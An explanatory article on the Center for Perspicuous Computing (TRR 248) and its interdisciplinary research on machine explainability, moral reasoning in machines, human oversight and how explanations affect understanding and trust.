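# Center for Perspicuous Computing (TRR 248): the philosophy, law and psychology of machine explainability

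## What is the Center for Perspicuous Computing, and why do philosophers, lawyers and psychologists work with it?

The Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC) is a German research centre that studies how to build computer systems people can understand and control. Its formal title is Transregional Collaborative Research Centre 248, "Foundations of Perspicuous Software Systems", or TRR 248. Saarland University in Saarbrücken and TU Dresden run it. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of university research, has paid for it since January 2019. Most of its members are computer scientists, and many of them work on verification, which means checking mathematically that a program meets its specification. A smaller group of philosophers, lawyers and psychologists works with them on what people need to know about a machine and who has a duty to tell them. Some of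 this group belong to the centre, and others collaborate with it on separate funding.

The centre began with a concern about software in general. According to *Research*, CPEC's overview of its programme, software has created many new opportunities, but people have lost much of their ability to understand and control the results. The overview attributes this to the way engineers build systems. Programs compute outcomes and pass them on without any built-in means of explaining or justifying them.

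On 26 November 2018, Saarland University's *Perspicuous Computing in focus of new CRC* (2018) announced the DFG's decision to found the centre. The first grant was eleven million euros over four years, for 15 subprojects. Saarland Informatics Campus' *New Collaborative Research Center*, the press release on the founding, illustrates the need for explainable systems with the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the release, the sensors had recognised the woman, but the on-board computer had dismissed their signal as false, and experts needed weeks to establish this. Holger Hermanns, the Saarbrücken computer scientist who led the centre until the end of 2024, compared the goal to a navigation device that tells the driver what to do and also why.

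### Perspicuity, and the diesel scandal as an example

"Perspicuous" means clearly expressed and easily understood. The centre calls a system perspicuous if it can make its behaviour understandable to the people who deal with it. The DFG's *TRR 248*, the funder's public record of the grant, divides this task into two steps. Formal methods first produce an "explication", a mathematical structure that accounts for the system's behaviour. Methods from human-computer interaction, visualisation and language processing then turn the explication into an explanation that people can follow. Psychology matters in the second step because a correct and complete explication can still mean nothing to the driver or loan applicant who receives it.

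The centre studies perspicuity at three stages of a system's life. Design time is when engineers specify, build and check the system. Run time is when the system is in use, and a driver or operator may have to react within seconds. Inspection time comes afterwards, when investigators need to reconstruct what the system did because something went wrong or someone wants to improve it.

The Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015 shows why all three matter. Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and properly limited the exhaust only while the test ran. In an interview with Barbara Steffen, Hermanns named the affair as a prime example of what he studies (Hermanns and Steffen, in *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*). The software used no artificial intelligence. The manufacturer, rather than an outside attacker, had put in functions that worked against car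 owners and society, a practice Hermanns and his co-authors call "software doping".

An authority able to analyse the code might have found the routine before the cars went on sale, but in Hermanns's view the experts at Germany's motor transport authority could measure exhaust and knew little about software analysis. Owners could not see what their engines emitted on the road. One of the centre's early results is an app that shows drivers the exhaust values of their diesel cars in real time, as Saarland Informatics Campus reported in 2022 in *Collaborative Research Center on Perspicuous Computing receives another double-digit million amount*. Inspection was also slow, and Hermanns noted that some seven years after the scandal broke, courts were still hearing cases that depended partly on deciphering the software.

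Hermanns dates his work on perspicuity to about 2016, which fits the timing of the scandal, but he does not say that the scandal led to it. Kevin Baum, a philosopher and computer scientist who had joined Hermanns's group in February 2015, gives a different starting point. In *Let's Talk AI with Kevin Baum* (Baum and Steffen), he recalls that Hermanns prompted him that year to start "Ethics for Nerds", an ethics course for computer science students. Baum and Hermanns combined the two interests in a 2024 article on software doping and human oversight, which they wrote with colleagues from law and psychology.

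### The basic terms

Explainability is a system's capacity to give particular people, in a particular context, information that lets them understand some aspect of the system. Baum distinguishes it from justification and transparency. Justification concerns whether an output is correct or appropriate, and a system can explain even a bad decision well. Transparency means giving outsiders access to information such as a system's formal properties or training data, whether or not they can make sense of it.

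The "particular people" in the definition are stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in a system, including its users, developers, regulators and deployers, and the people its decisions affect. A developer looking for a fault wants different information from an applicant whom a bank has turned down, so when the group asks whether a system is explainable, it usually specifies for whom. Timo Speith, another philosopher with a computer science degree, says his personal mission is to make AI comprehensible and beneficial to every stakeholder (Speith and Steffen, 2025, *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith*).

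Machine ethics is the study of how to constrain a machine's behaviour so that it is morally acceptable. Trust is a person's attitude to a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. People can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Hermanns mentions people who trust an app because a celebrity endorses it, and he would rather work on trustworthiness because trust seems to him chiefly subjective. Baum describes trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one has good expectations about another's behaviour, and he thinks people can trust an AI system in much the way they trust an institution. Some philosophers reject this because they think current AI systems are the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy at all.

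Human oversight is supervision of a system by at least one person who can normally influence its operation or effects, so someone who watches a screen but cannot intervene is not overseeing the system.

### How the collaboration grew, and who paid for it

The interdisciplinary work is older than the centre. Baum dates its beginnings to around 2016 and 2017. The first publication listed on the University of Bayreuth page *Dr. Timo Speith* is a 2018 conference paper by Baum, Hermanns and Speith on machine ethics and machine explainability, which appeared before TRR 248 existed. The paper's web address belongs to POWVER, a project for which Hermanns held an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). A 2019 follow-up, which sketches a framework combining the two fields, credits an ERC grant and other programmes.

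POWVER, short for "Power to the People. Verified.", was built on an idea that Hermanns argues for: people who own a phone, a car or a battery charger should have the right to inspect its software, and perhaps to change it. An owner might want a charger to stop at 70 per cent to spare the battery. Because a careless change could overheat the battery and start a fire, Hermanns proposes that the owner submit the altered code to a verification tool, which would return a proof that the charger still stays within its safety limits. POWVER shared the centre's aim of giving ordinary people control over machines, but it had separate funding.

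Money also came from the Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder independent of the carmaker. Since 2018 it has supported Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project that brings together philosophy, psychology, law and computer science. Baum describes its main question as whether explainable AI methods deliver what people expect of them, such as fairer systems or more responsible decisions by the humans who act on a system's output. People in this project produced much of the group's best-known work on stakeholders, understanding and trust.

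According to Baum, the researchers first looked for a single question that would appeal to every discipline, but found that words like "accountability" and "trustworthiness" meant different things to different members. They now agree on a shared vocabulary before they frame a question. Each discipline then works on the question separately, and the team meets again to combine the results. This helps to explain why so many of the group's papers contain pages of definitions and conceptual models.

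Hermanns describes the centre and the interdisciplinary research on explainability as two separate activities. They were only loosely linked during the first funding period. According to CPEC's news archive, the psychologist Markus Langer, then at Saarland University, gave a talk in May 2021 on explainable AI from the perspective of applied psychology, and the centre supported a new workshop on requirements engineering for explainable systems the same year. None of the principal researchers named in the 2018 press release came from law, psychology or philosophy.

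### Project E7

That changed with the second period, which began in January 2023 with about 13 million euros. Announcing the extension, CPEC (2022) promised a "societal dimension" and named six new principal investigators, including Langer for psychology and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden for law. The centre also set up project E7, "Perspicuity and Societal Risk", to study how people must design, regulate and use systems, with respect to perspicuity, so that human oversight is effective and reduces risk. According to CPEC's *E7*, the researchers take their cases from run time and inspection time and examine each pairing of the technical, legal and psychological perspectives. They aim to write guidelines for the rest of the centre and provide a basis for policymaking.

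*CPEC*, a project description from the law chair at TU Dresden, explains why the project focuses on human oversight. Perspicuity can remove some risks in advance, for example by making important properties of a system verifiable. Oversight is meant for risks that are hard to avoid beforehand. A drone that flies precisely under controlled conditions may still cause a fatal accident in a situation its designers did not foresee. A system that supports decisions about job applicants may be more accurate than experts and still produce biased results for a minority group. According to both ethics guidelines and legislation, people should supervise such systems, and perspicuity helps them do it. The chair considers it unclear how the technical foundations of perspicuity fit with the legal duties.

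Hermanns's account of the same problem shows why computer scientists cannot settle it alone. European legislation, above all the EU AI Act, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen university applicants. He thinks this is partly meant to make a qualified person responsible, so that familiar arrangements like insurance and compensation work again even though the technology remains flawed. Engineers then have to decide how the system communicates with the overseer and how the overseer can influence it. Lawyers have to say when the overseer is liable. Psychologists see a new kind of job with its own stresses and limits. The underlying philosophical question is what a person must understand and be able to do before it is fair to hold them responsible.

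Philosophy nevertheless has a weaker formal position in the centre than law or psychology. No philosopher heads a project. Hermanns and Lauber-Rönsberg head E7, and Baum takes part in it as a member from another institute. The DFG, which funds the centre, lists E7 under social and organisational psychology, private law and theoretical computer science in its entry *Perspicuity and Societal Risk*. A description of the same title from CERTAIN, a research centre on trusted AI that Baum helped to build, pairs law with ethics instead of psychology. Langer leads a different project with the computer scientist Isabel Valera, on explications that people can act on in their own context. The philosophers' influence has come mainly through joint papers and through EIS, and readers have to check each paper's acknowledgements to see what TRR 248 funded.

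### The researchers and where they work now

Several of the people who started this work in Saarbrücken have since left the university. Baum worked in Hermanns's group for almost eight years, until December 2022, according to the CV in Baum (2024), and then moved to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), also in Saarbrücken. He now leads its group on Responsible AI and Machine Ethics and sits on the executive board of CERTAIN, which he used to head. Since June 2026 he has also been a research associate at Oxford, where, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Kevin Baum*, he works with Johann Laux on putting the AI Act's oversight requirement into practice. His DFKI group continues the early interest in machine ethics. DFKI describes an approach that combines explicit moral principles with machine learning and leaves the final decision to humans.

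Speith earned his doctorate at Saarland University with a 2023 dissertation on machine ethics and machine explainability, and is now a fixed-term lecturer in philosophy at the University of Bayreuth. He works at the chair of Lena Kästner, a philosopher of science and mind who leads EIS. Kästner was a junior professor in Saarbrücken from 2019 to 2022 and has since held the Bayreuth professorship for philosophy, computer science and artificial intelligence, according to the University of Bayreuth's *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner*. She specialises in scientific explanation, especially explanation by mechanisms, so she came to explainable AI with a developed view of what an explanation is.

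The Explainable Intelligent Systems team spans philosophy, law and psychology. Eva Schmidt, professor of theoretical philosophy at TU Dortmund, works on reasons for belief and action. Ulla Wessels works on practical philosophy at Saarland University. Georg Borges, who directs the university's Institute of Legal Informatics, leads the legal work with researchers such as Andreas Sesing. Langer, an organisational psychologist, studies how people deal with AI in areas such as recruitment and medicine. Sarah Sterz, who trained in computer science and philosophy, works on ethics and rationality and has co-written several of the group's papers on oversight. Hermanns remains at Saarland University and Lauber-Rönsberg at TU Dresden.

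### The third and last funding period

On 26 November 2026 the DFG (2026) announced that it would extend 20 collaborative research centres, including TRR 248. TU Dresden's *Für verständliche und kontrollierbare Softwaresysteme* (2026) puts the new grant at about 13 million euros for 2027 to 2030, which brings the total for the three grants to roughly 37 million. This is the last funding period, because the DFG funds such centres for at most twelve years. The centre now has about a hundred researchers. Raimund Dachselt, a Dresden specialist in human-computer interaction, has been its spokesperson since January 2025.

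The announcement does not list the subprojects for the new period, so it is unclear whether E7 or a successor will be among them. The subject itself looks likely to remain part of the centre's work. TU Dresden names psychology, law and philosophy alongside computer science as the centre's disciplines. The AI Act's demand for effective human control presupposes that people can access and understand a system's relevant states and the basis of its decisions, and TU Dresden calls this a core topic of the centre.

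## Why would a machine that behaves morally still need to explain itself?

Several years before the AI Act, the group argued on moral grounds that people need access to the basis of a machine's decisions. In *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) argue that machine ethics and explainability depend on each other. Moral behaviour, even when engineers have verified it, is not enough to justify people's trust in an autonomous system. The system must also be able to explain its decisions by referring to the moral reasoning behind them.

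Even a machine that behaves morally needs to explain itself, because it acts on incomplete knowledge. A care robot that relies on probabilities will sometimes leave a patient who turns out to be in danger. Someone who sees this cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the robot took a reasonable risk, malfunctioned or followed a rule that its maker wrote to save power. An explanation can show which of these happened only if it includes the moral considerations. A report on the battery level would not show whether the robot had a good enough reason to leave.

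A long record of good results is some reason to trust a robot that fetches water without an explanation, as it is for medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. It is a weaker reason to trust systems that advise judges or politicians, which the three authors also have in mind, because these officials have to justify individual decisions in a liberal democracy. An earlier paper by Baum, Köhl and Schmidt, *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, compared machines with trustworthy people. On its account, a trustworthy system must do its job for permissible reasons and give accurate, understandable explanations.

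### The hospital robot

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, turn the argument into a design and develop it with a toy example. A robot looks after up to three hospital patients in separate rooms. Travel drains its battery, and once it starts charging it cannot stop until the battery is full. Patients can send requests at any time, for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The requests don't specify the task, because patients who could state a priority might always claim the highest one. The robot tracks its position and energy level, and it has probabilities for the possible tasks. It can either answer the request or charge.

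The usual way to program such a choice is to maximise expected utility. The designer gives each outcome a value, and the machine weights the values by their probabilities and adds them up. The paper takes the view that this is not enough. Suppose the robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation now, but resuscitating them would leave it without enough power to return to its charging station. If further emergencies are likely, expected utility can favour leaving to charge. Some ethicists would say the robot ought to save the patient in front of it. The paper argues that even those who disagree should not want to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it leave would not trust it.

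A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, could reply that lost trust is also a bad outcome and belongs in the calculation. Baum and colleagues accept that this might work for a full moral agent that took such effects into account. But they want explicit constraints on what the robot may do, because current machines are not full moral agents and many people reject consequentialism.

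### Ranked principles and the deontic filter

These constraints are moral principles, modelled as conditionals: if the world is in a certain state, only certain options are permissible. The designers rank the principles, and when more than one applies, the robot follows the highest-ranked one. If several tie for the highest rank, the robot may do only what all of them permit.

The deontic filter removes every option that the decisive principles forbid. From the options that remain, the robot picks the one with the highest expected utility and breaks ties at random. In the hospital, the filter works as follows:

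- If the request hides a high-priority task, the robot must answer it.
- If the task is low-priority and the battery would not cover both the task and the trip back to the charging station, the robot must charge.
- In all other cases, it may do either.

If principles of the same rank conflict, the robot may have no permissible option left, in which case it will stop. Designers who want it to keep working have to rule out such conflicts beforehand.

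The larger problem is what the robot would need to know. The principles are objective in that they depend on the actual state of the world, not on the robot's beliefs about it. The paper uses this form because laws and social norms usually take it. But to apply the principles, the robot would have to know which task the request hides, and the design withholds exactly that. According to the paper, machine ethics becomes quite simple with perfect knowledge, but the robot lacks it, so the filter cannot run as designed.

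### The argument graph

The authors' solution is to replace the filter with a graph of arguments in three layers.

In the first layer, the robot goes through every state of the world that fits what it knows. For each principle that applies in a state, it builds an argument. For example, it may argue that the request really concerns a resuscitation, that answering is the only permissible option in that case, and that answering is therefore permissible. Each principle has a relevance, a number that rises with the principle's rank.

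The second layer collects the arguments for each option. Each argument supplies a pro tanto reason, which counts for the option to some degree but can be outweighed. Its force is the probability of the case multiplied by the relevance of the principle. The robot adds up the forces for each option.

In the third layer, it adds the option's expected utility, and the option with the highest total wins:

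total = sum of (probability of case × relevance of principle) + expected utility

The robot stores the graph as the basis for an explanation. The graph contains the reasons that produced the decision, so nobody has to reconstruct them later. A person with the same principles and probabilities could repeat the calculation and get the same result. The proposal leaves open how to turn a graph, which might contain a very large number of cases, into an explanation that a patient could use.

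The numbers in this example are invented. With probability 0.1, a request is for a resuscitation, and the principle that favours answering has a relevance of 10. With probability 0.6, it is for a trivial task that the battery doesn't have enough charge to complete, and the principle that favours charging has a relevance of 2. Otherwise, no principle applies. The expected utility is 0.3 for answering and 0.4 for charging.

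| Version | Answering | Charging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6 | Charge |
| Relevance of resuscitation raised to 20 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6 | Answer |
| Relevance 20, both utilities multiplied by 10 | 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5.0 | 0.6 × 2 + 4 = 5.2 | Charge |

The first change shows that the ranking of principles does not determine what the robot does. The framework requires only that a higher-ranked principle gets a higher number, and both 10 and 20 meet that condition. The second change is more troubling because multiplying every utility by ten reverses the decision. In an ordinary expected-utility calculation it would make no difference, because the unit is arbitrary. Adding moral force to utility makes sense only if both are on a common scale, and the paper does not supply one.

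The paper gives a reason for adding moral force and utility together. If the robot first filtered its options by moral force, a negligible difference could rule out an option that was far better for its task. Multiplying the two would avoid this as well, but it can give a different result from adding them. Suppose one option has a moral force of 18 and a utility of 3, and another has 10 for each. Addition favours the first by 21 to 20, while multiplication favours the second by 100 to 54, because it penalises imbalance. The paper argues for addition on the grounds that reasons are like forces that pull an agent towards an option, but it leaves the final choice open.

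Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They point out that a promise and a harm are different kinds of reason, so we should expect reasons to be more than numbers that can always be added. They discuss reward signals, not the 2019 framework, but the doubt also applies to that framework's sums. Baum and colleagues themselves call simple summation controversial and leave the question to later research.

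### Losing guarantees

The paper concedes that this method makes strong guarantees about the robot's behaviour practically impossible. For example, nobody can verify in advance that it will try to save a life whenever there is the smallest hope. In the first row of the table, it goes off to charge despite a one-in-ten chance that someone needs resuscitation. Designers could prevent this by giving the resuscitation principle infinite weight, but the robot would then have to answer every request that might involve an emergency. Two principles with infinite weight could also conflict and leave it with no permissible option.

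They reply that the robot still acts on the best reasons available and can explain itself. Its behaviour may not be verifiably ethical, but it "always is justifiable". They think this is the right result for many settings but not all. For autonomous weapons or trading systems, they would let the filter override usefulness completely, even if the system then sometimes stopped.

Calling a decision "justifiable" is a limited claim, because it depends on the numbers that the designers chose. Two robots, one with a relevance of 10 and the other with 20, could reach opposite decisions, each supported by a correct calculation. The graph lets people find the disputed number and object to it, which they could not do if the designers had hidden the same judgement in a single utility function.

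Speith's dissertation *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), which TRR 248 and the Volkswagen Foundation helped to fund, rebuilds the framework and simplifies its mathematics. Its main addition is a class of "subjective" principles, which apply once the probability of a relevant situation reaches a set threshold. For example, a hospital could require the robot to answer whenever the chance that a patient is dying is at least 5 per cent. The robot can check such a rule against its own probabilities, which removes part of the knowledge problem, though someone still has to choose the threshold. For cases of full knowledge, Speith also proposes a "hard" deontic filter that continues down the ranking as long as at least one option remains.

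The dissertation then sets out criteria for a good explanation, including comprehensibility, assessability and fidelity, which means that the explanation matches what the system actually does. Most of the existing explanation methods that Speith examines fail these criteria, while the framework can meet them in principle. His case for the framework is weaker evidence than a test with users would be, because he argues from its design, helped invent it and developed the criteria himself. Speith also considers whether people should build moral machines at all. *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* lists undermining human autonomy among the risks. The dissertation concludes that the research is worthwhile, especially with support from explainability.

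### Reasons for the person who decides

In many settings a machine only makes a recommendation, and a person decides. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this person often needs the machine's reasons in order to be morally responsible for the decision.

In one example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman who applies for a management post, because of her race and gender. April can rightly blame him. If a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reasons and excludes her, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

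The paper gives two reasons for closing it. The first is that people who can expect blame have an incentive to decide carefully. The second is justice. April seems to be in a different position from someone harmed by a natural disaster, because people built and used the system that wronged her. She should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

The paper argues that the obvious alternative, blaming the developers or the company that bought the system, often fails. So many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to say who is at fault. Even a well-tested system can produce a biased result that nobody could have foreseen. It may also be the least biased system anyone could build, in which case its makers have done nothing wrong. The paper therefore recommends a human in the loop, who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision. It allows exceptions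 where the stakes are very low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time for a handover, as with some decisions by self-driving cars.

Putting Herbert in the loop does not automatically make him responsible. Philosophers widely accept an epistemic condition on direct responsibility, which requires a person to be aware, or in a position to be aware, of what they are doing and its likely consequences. If Herbert sees only a low score, he knows he is rejecting April but may have no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He might then be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

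The paper favours reason explanations, which give the considerations that speak for a recommendation. It supports this with a case in which the human and the system disagree. The system's recommendation may be the best one given its own information, while the human knows a further fact that would show it to be terrible. The human can discover this only by combining that fact with the system's information. Suppose the system recommends a candidate because she speaks Portuguese and the company has an office in Lisbon, but Herbert knows that the office is about to close. A score of 92 out of 100 would not help him, but the reason would show him at once that his information matters. Without the reason, according to the paper, it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the bad decision.

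Most hiring systems have no argument graph from which to take such reasons. In the 2019 paper, Baum, Hermanns and Speith suggest that one could derive a graph afterwards, perhaps by observing the system from outside, but they warn that its reasons might not be the true ones and leave this problem to future research. If the system ranked April last because of her race and an explanation tool cited her lack of management experience, Herbert would approve the decision with more confidence, unaware that it was discriminatory. This is why the 2017 paper required explanations to be accurate as well as graspable.

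### Agents that learn reasons

One way to avoid after-the-fact reasons is to build a machine that uses reasons to decide. The 2019 paper mentioned a framework based directly on reasons as a possible next step, and Baum has pursued this with colleagues at DFKI. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns a task through reinforcement learning but may choose only actions that fit its moral reasons.

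The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it moves onto a square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water, and people in the water drown unless the agent pulls them out. The design uses a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which reasons take the form of default rules that hold unless stronger ones defeat them. One rule is that the agent should wait if someone is on the bridge, and another is that it should rescue anyone who is drowning.

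The agent starts without any rules and learns them through correction:

1. It identifies the morally relevant facts, works out which rules apply and checks whether it can follow all of them.
2. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, it picks one at random. It then blocks every action that does not fit the rule it picked.
3. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, objects if the action was wrong. The judge names the obligation that the agent violated and the reason for it.
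4. The agent adds the missing rule if necessary and ranks it above the rules it followed instead.

Suppose someone is drowning and another person on the bridge blocks the agent's way. The agent happens to wait. The judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning, and from then on the agent gives rescue priority. This ranking is open to dispute, since the agent will now push one person into dangerous water to reach another. The method records the judge's view but does not show that the view is correct.

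The paper distinguishes actions supported by the agent's own reasons from actions supported by the reasons that actually exist. An agent that has not yet learned to put rescue first can be justified in the first sense even when it waits and someone drowns.

Unlike the hospital robot, the new agent needs no common scale, because it ranks reasons without giving them numbers and never trades them against utility. It also brings back the filter, which could make firmer guarantees possible. But the new agent can observe that someone is drowning, whereas the hospital robot's difficulty was uncertainty about what a request contained. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis that Baum advised, discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness.

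The thesis also contains the first implementation. In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned rules from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. The judge giving the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so the tests show that the agent can learn a consistent moral view that someone has already written down. The tests did not cover feedback from people who contradict themselves or each other.

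Fixed priorities raise another difficulty. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a different system for ranking values in the same order everywhere, because philosophers generally think that the relative importance of two moral factors can change with the situation. Saving a child outweighs keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation the promise might matter more than someone's welfare. The bridge agent can add more specific rules when a judge corrects it, but only after it has made the mistake.

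The latest version extends the approach to AI agents of almost any design, including language models. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla, Baum and colleagues, 2026), which TRR 248 helped fund, describes a system with three modules. A moral module uses explicit reasons to determine which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI agent, chooses how to pursue its goal within those limits. A guard checks each specific action and blocks those that do not comply.

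The example is an AI therapist, though it is not meant to endorse using AI in therapy. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The system has a rule to protect sensitive data and treats the patient's location as sensitive, so it does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable, and the moral module adds a rule that overrides the privacy rule. If the patient also asks the system not to intervene, the new rule conflicts with an existing one about respecting patients' wishes, and neither has priority. The moral module then permits either course, and the decision-making module chooses between them.

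In that situation the explicit reasons explain why both options were open, but not why the system took one of them. The part of the system that is hardest to explain, typically a neural network, makes that choice. An adviser can add a priority afterwards, as on the bridge. Jahn and colleagues report early implementations for reinforcement learning and language models and are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much the moral limits reduce performance and how reliably the system keeps to them, and to study how well it takes advice from real human overseers.

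## Do explanations help people understand a system and trust it rightly?

Even an accurate account of a machine's reasons helps only if the person who receives it can do something with it. Langer, Oster and colleagues describe how explanations are supposed to help in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), which TRR 248 helped to fund. They draw on more than 100 publications that call explainability indispensable for some desideratum, meaning something a stakeholder wants from a system. The paper lists 29 desiderata, including fairness, safety, accountability and trust. Most of the publications offered no evidence that explanations help to achieve these desiderata.

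### From an explanation method to a satisfied stakeholder

In the paper's model, an explanation method extracts information from a system. A stakeholder engages with this information and understands the system better, which affects whether the desideratum is satisfied. Context matters too, because someone under time pressure may learn less from the same information, and someone with more at stake may need to understand more.

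A desideratum such as fairness can be satisfied in two ways. It is "substantially" satisfied if the system is fair, and "epistemically" satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether the system is fair. Explanations mainly help with epistemic satisfaction. A regulator who learns that a system breaks an ethical rule has not made the system ethical, although a developer may be able to use the finding to repair it.

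The case of April, the rejected job applicant from the previous section, shows where the process can fail. She wants to know whether the hiring system treated her fairly.

The explanation method may not produce the information a person needs. April needs to know whether her race or gender influenced her score, or how the system treats different groups. A "local" method, which explains a single output, could list the features that most affected her score. A "global" method, which describes the system's overall behaviour, would be more useful to a regulator. Methods that only observe inputs and outputs work on any system but tend to be less accurate and less detailed. The employer may also have a reason to withhold information, since applicants who know how a selection test works can game it.

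April may not understand an explanation she receives, such as a chart of feature weights. According to Langer and colleagues, often only developers and other experts can interpret the output of explanation methods. An expert could explain the chart to her, but would first have to understand the system.

Understanding the decision may also leave April no better off. If she learns that her gender lowered her score, she can tell that the system was unfair, but it has still rejected her. Someone has to correct the system or reverse the decision, however good the explanation is.

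The model helps with this kind of diagnosis. The employer should examine the explanation if April cannot say what influenced her score, and the system if she can but the score was unfair. The model doesn't show how strong any of the links are, and Langer and colleagues describe some of their matches between stakeholders and desiderata as "mostly common-sense".

### Understanding as a set of abilities

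The 2021 paper made understanding central but did not settle what it is. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities a person has in relation to a system. They want a concept that several disciplines can accept and that experiments can measure, whereas some philosophical accounts describe understanding purely in terms of mental representations, which are hard to observe. The paper, also partly funded by TRR 248, groups the abilities into six clusters.

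| Ability | What the person can do | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that April is ranked tenth |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate | April judges whether her gender played an improper role |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with a given input | A careers consultant foresees that April will rank well at a certain company |
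| Intervening | Change the input or the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows to be influential |
| Explaining | Say what caused an output or how the system's parts produce it | The manager tells April which qualifications counted |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they meet its requirements | A developer designs a fair and accurate ranking system |

Abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, but the order is loose, and Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. Someone who knows little about recruitment might be able to explain a ranking but not judge whether it was appropriate.

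People also need different abilities for different purposes. To find out whether her rejection was fair, April has to assess what led to it. An auditor who checks the whole system must also be able to predict whether it will keep meeting the chosen standard of fairness. To do better next time, April needs to know what to change in her application.

Researchers outside the group had already tested several of these abilities. They asked participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that used different strategies, predict how a model would classify new cases, or find the values in a decision tree that would change its result. Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing. They advise against relying on people's reports of their own understanding, because a person can feel they understand a system without having any of these abilities. Psychologists have found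 that people systematically overrate their understanding of everyday objects.

The main objection is that abilities result from understanding but don't constitute it. Speith and colleagues adapt this point from Krishnan, a critic of the demand for interpretable AI. A person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it, or might repeat an explanation by rote or guess an output correctly without understanding the system. Speith and colleagues reply that repeating by rote doesn't count as explaining, nor a lucky guess as predicting. Experimenters can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or to predict a range of hypothetical cases. They concede that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but defend them as a useful working account.

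That answer is good enough for most practical purposes. An inner grasp of the system does not help April if she cannot challenge a wrong decision. But the account should remain a working one. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, makes it a strict condition by counting a person as understanding something if and only if they have "one or several" of the relevant abilities. Read literally, this would mean April understands the hiring system as soon as she can read her rank.

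*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) instead separates "comprehension", knowing that something is the case, from "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something. April might know that work experience counted most but not know how to improve her application. This case also fits the six clusters, since she could explain the result but not intervene.

Krishnan would rather drop the debate about understanding and pursue aims such as fairness directly. Speith and colleagues reply that many of these aims require people to know similar things about a system, so those requirements are worth describing separately.

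### Searching for mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining AI requires searching for mechanisms inside a system, as life scientists do. A biologist explains how the heart pumps blood by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they work together. She may block one part to see what changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can study a trained neural network in a similar way, by looking for groups of components that perform a task and then altering them.

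Kästner and Crook argue for it on the grounds that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how the whole system works. A list of influential features might be enough for April, but not for someone who has to judge whether a system will remain safe in untested situations.

The main doubt is whether these methods produce that kind of understanding. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor whose design was fully known. The methods revealed patterns but did not satisfactorily explain how the chip processes information. The study was about neuroscience, but it also matters for AI because it suggests that complete access to a system's parts is not enough to understand the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's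 scope and standards as still evolving. Even if an account of a mechanism is correct, an expert would probably have to translate it for April.

### Why explanations need not raise trust

Many researchers assume that people will trust a system more if it explains itself. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and colleagues call this the "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis" and argue that the evidence does not support it as a general claim. Some experiments found that explanations increased trust, but a study by René Kizilcec found that too much information eroded trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that an explanation either made no difference or reduced trust.

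Langer and colleagues compiled a table of 67 publications that link explainability with trust without investigating the link empirically, and 11 that did investigate it. Of those 11, two found evidence for the link, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust:

- The person already trusts the system completely.
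- The explanation reveals a problem.
- The person cannot understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

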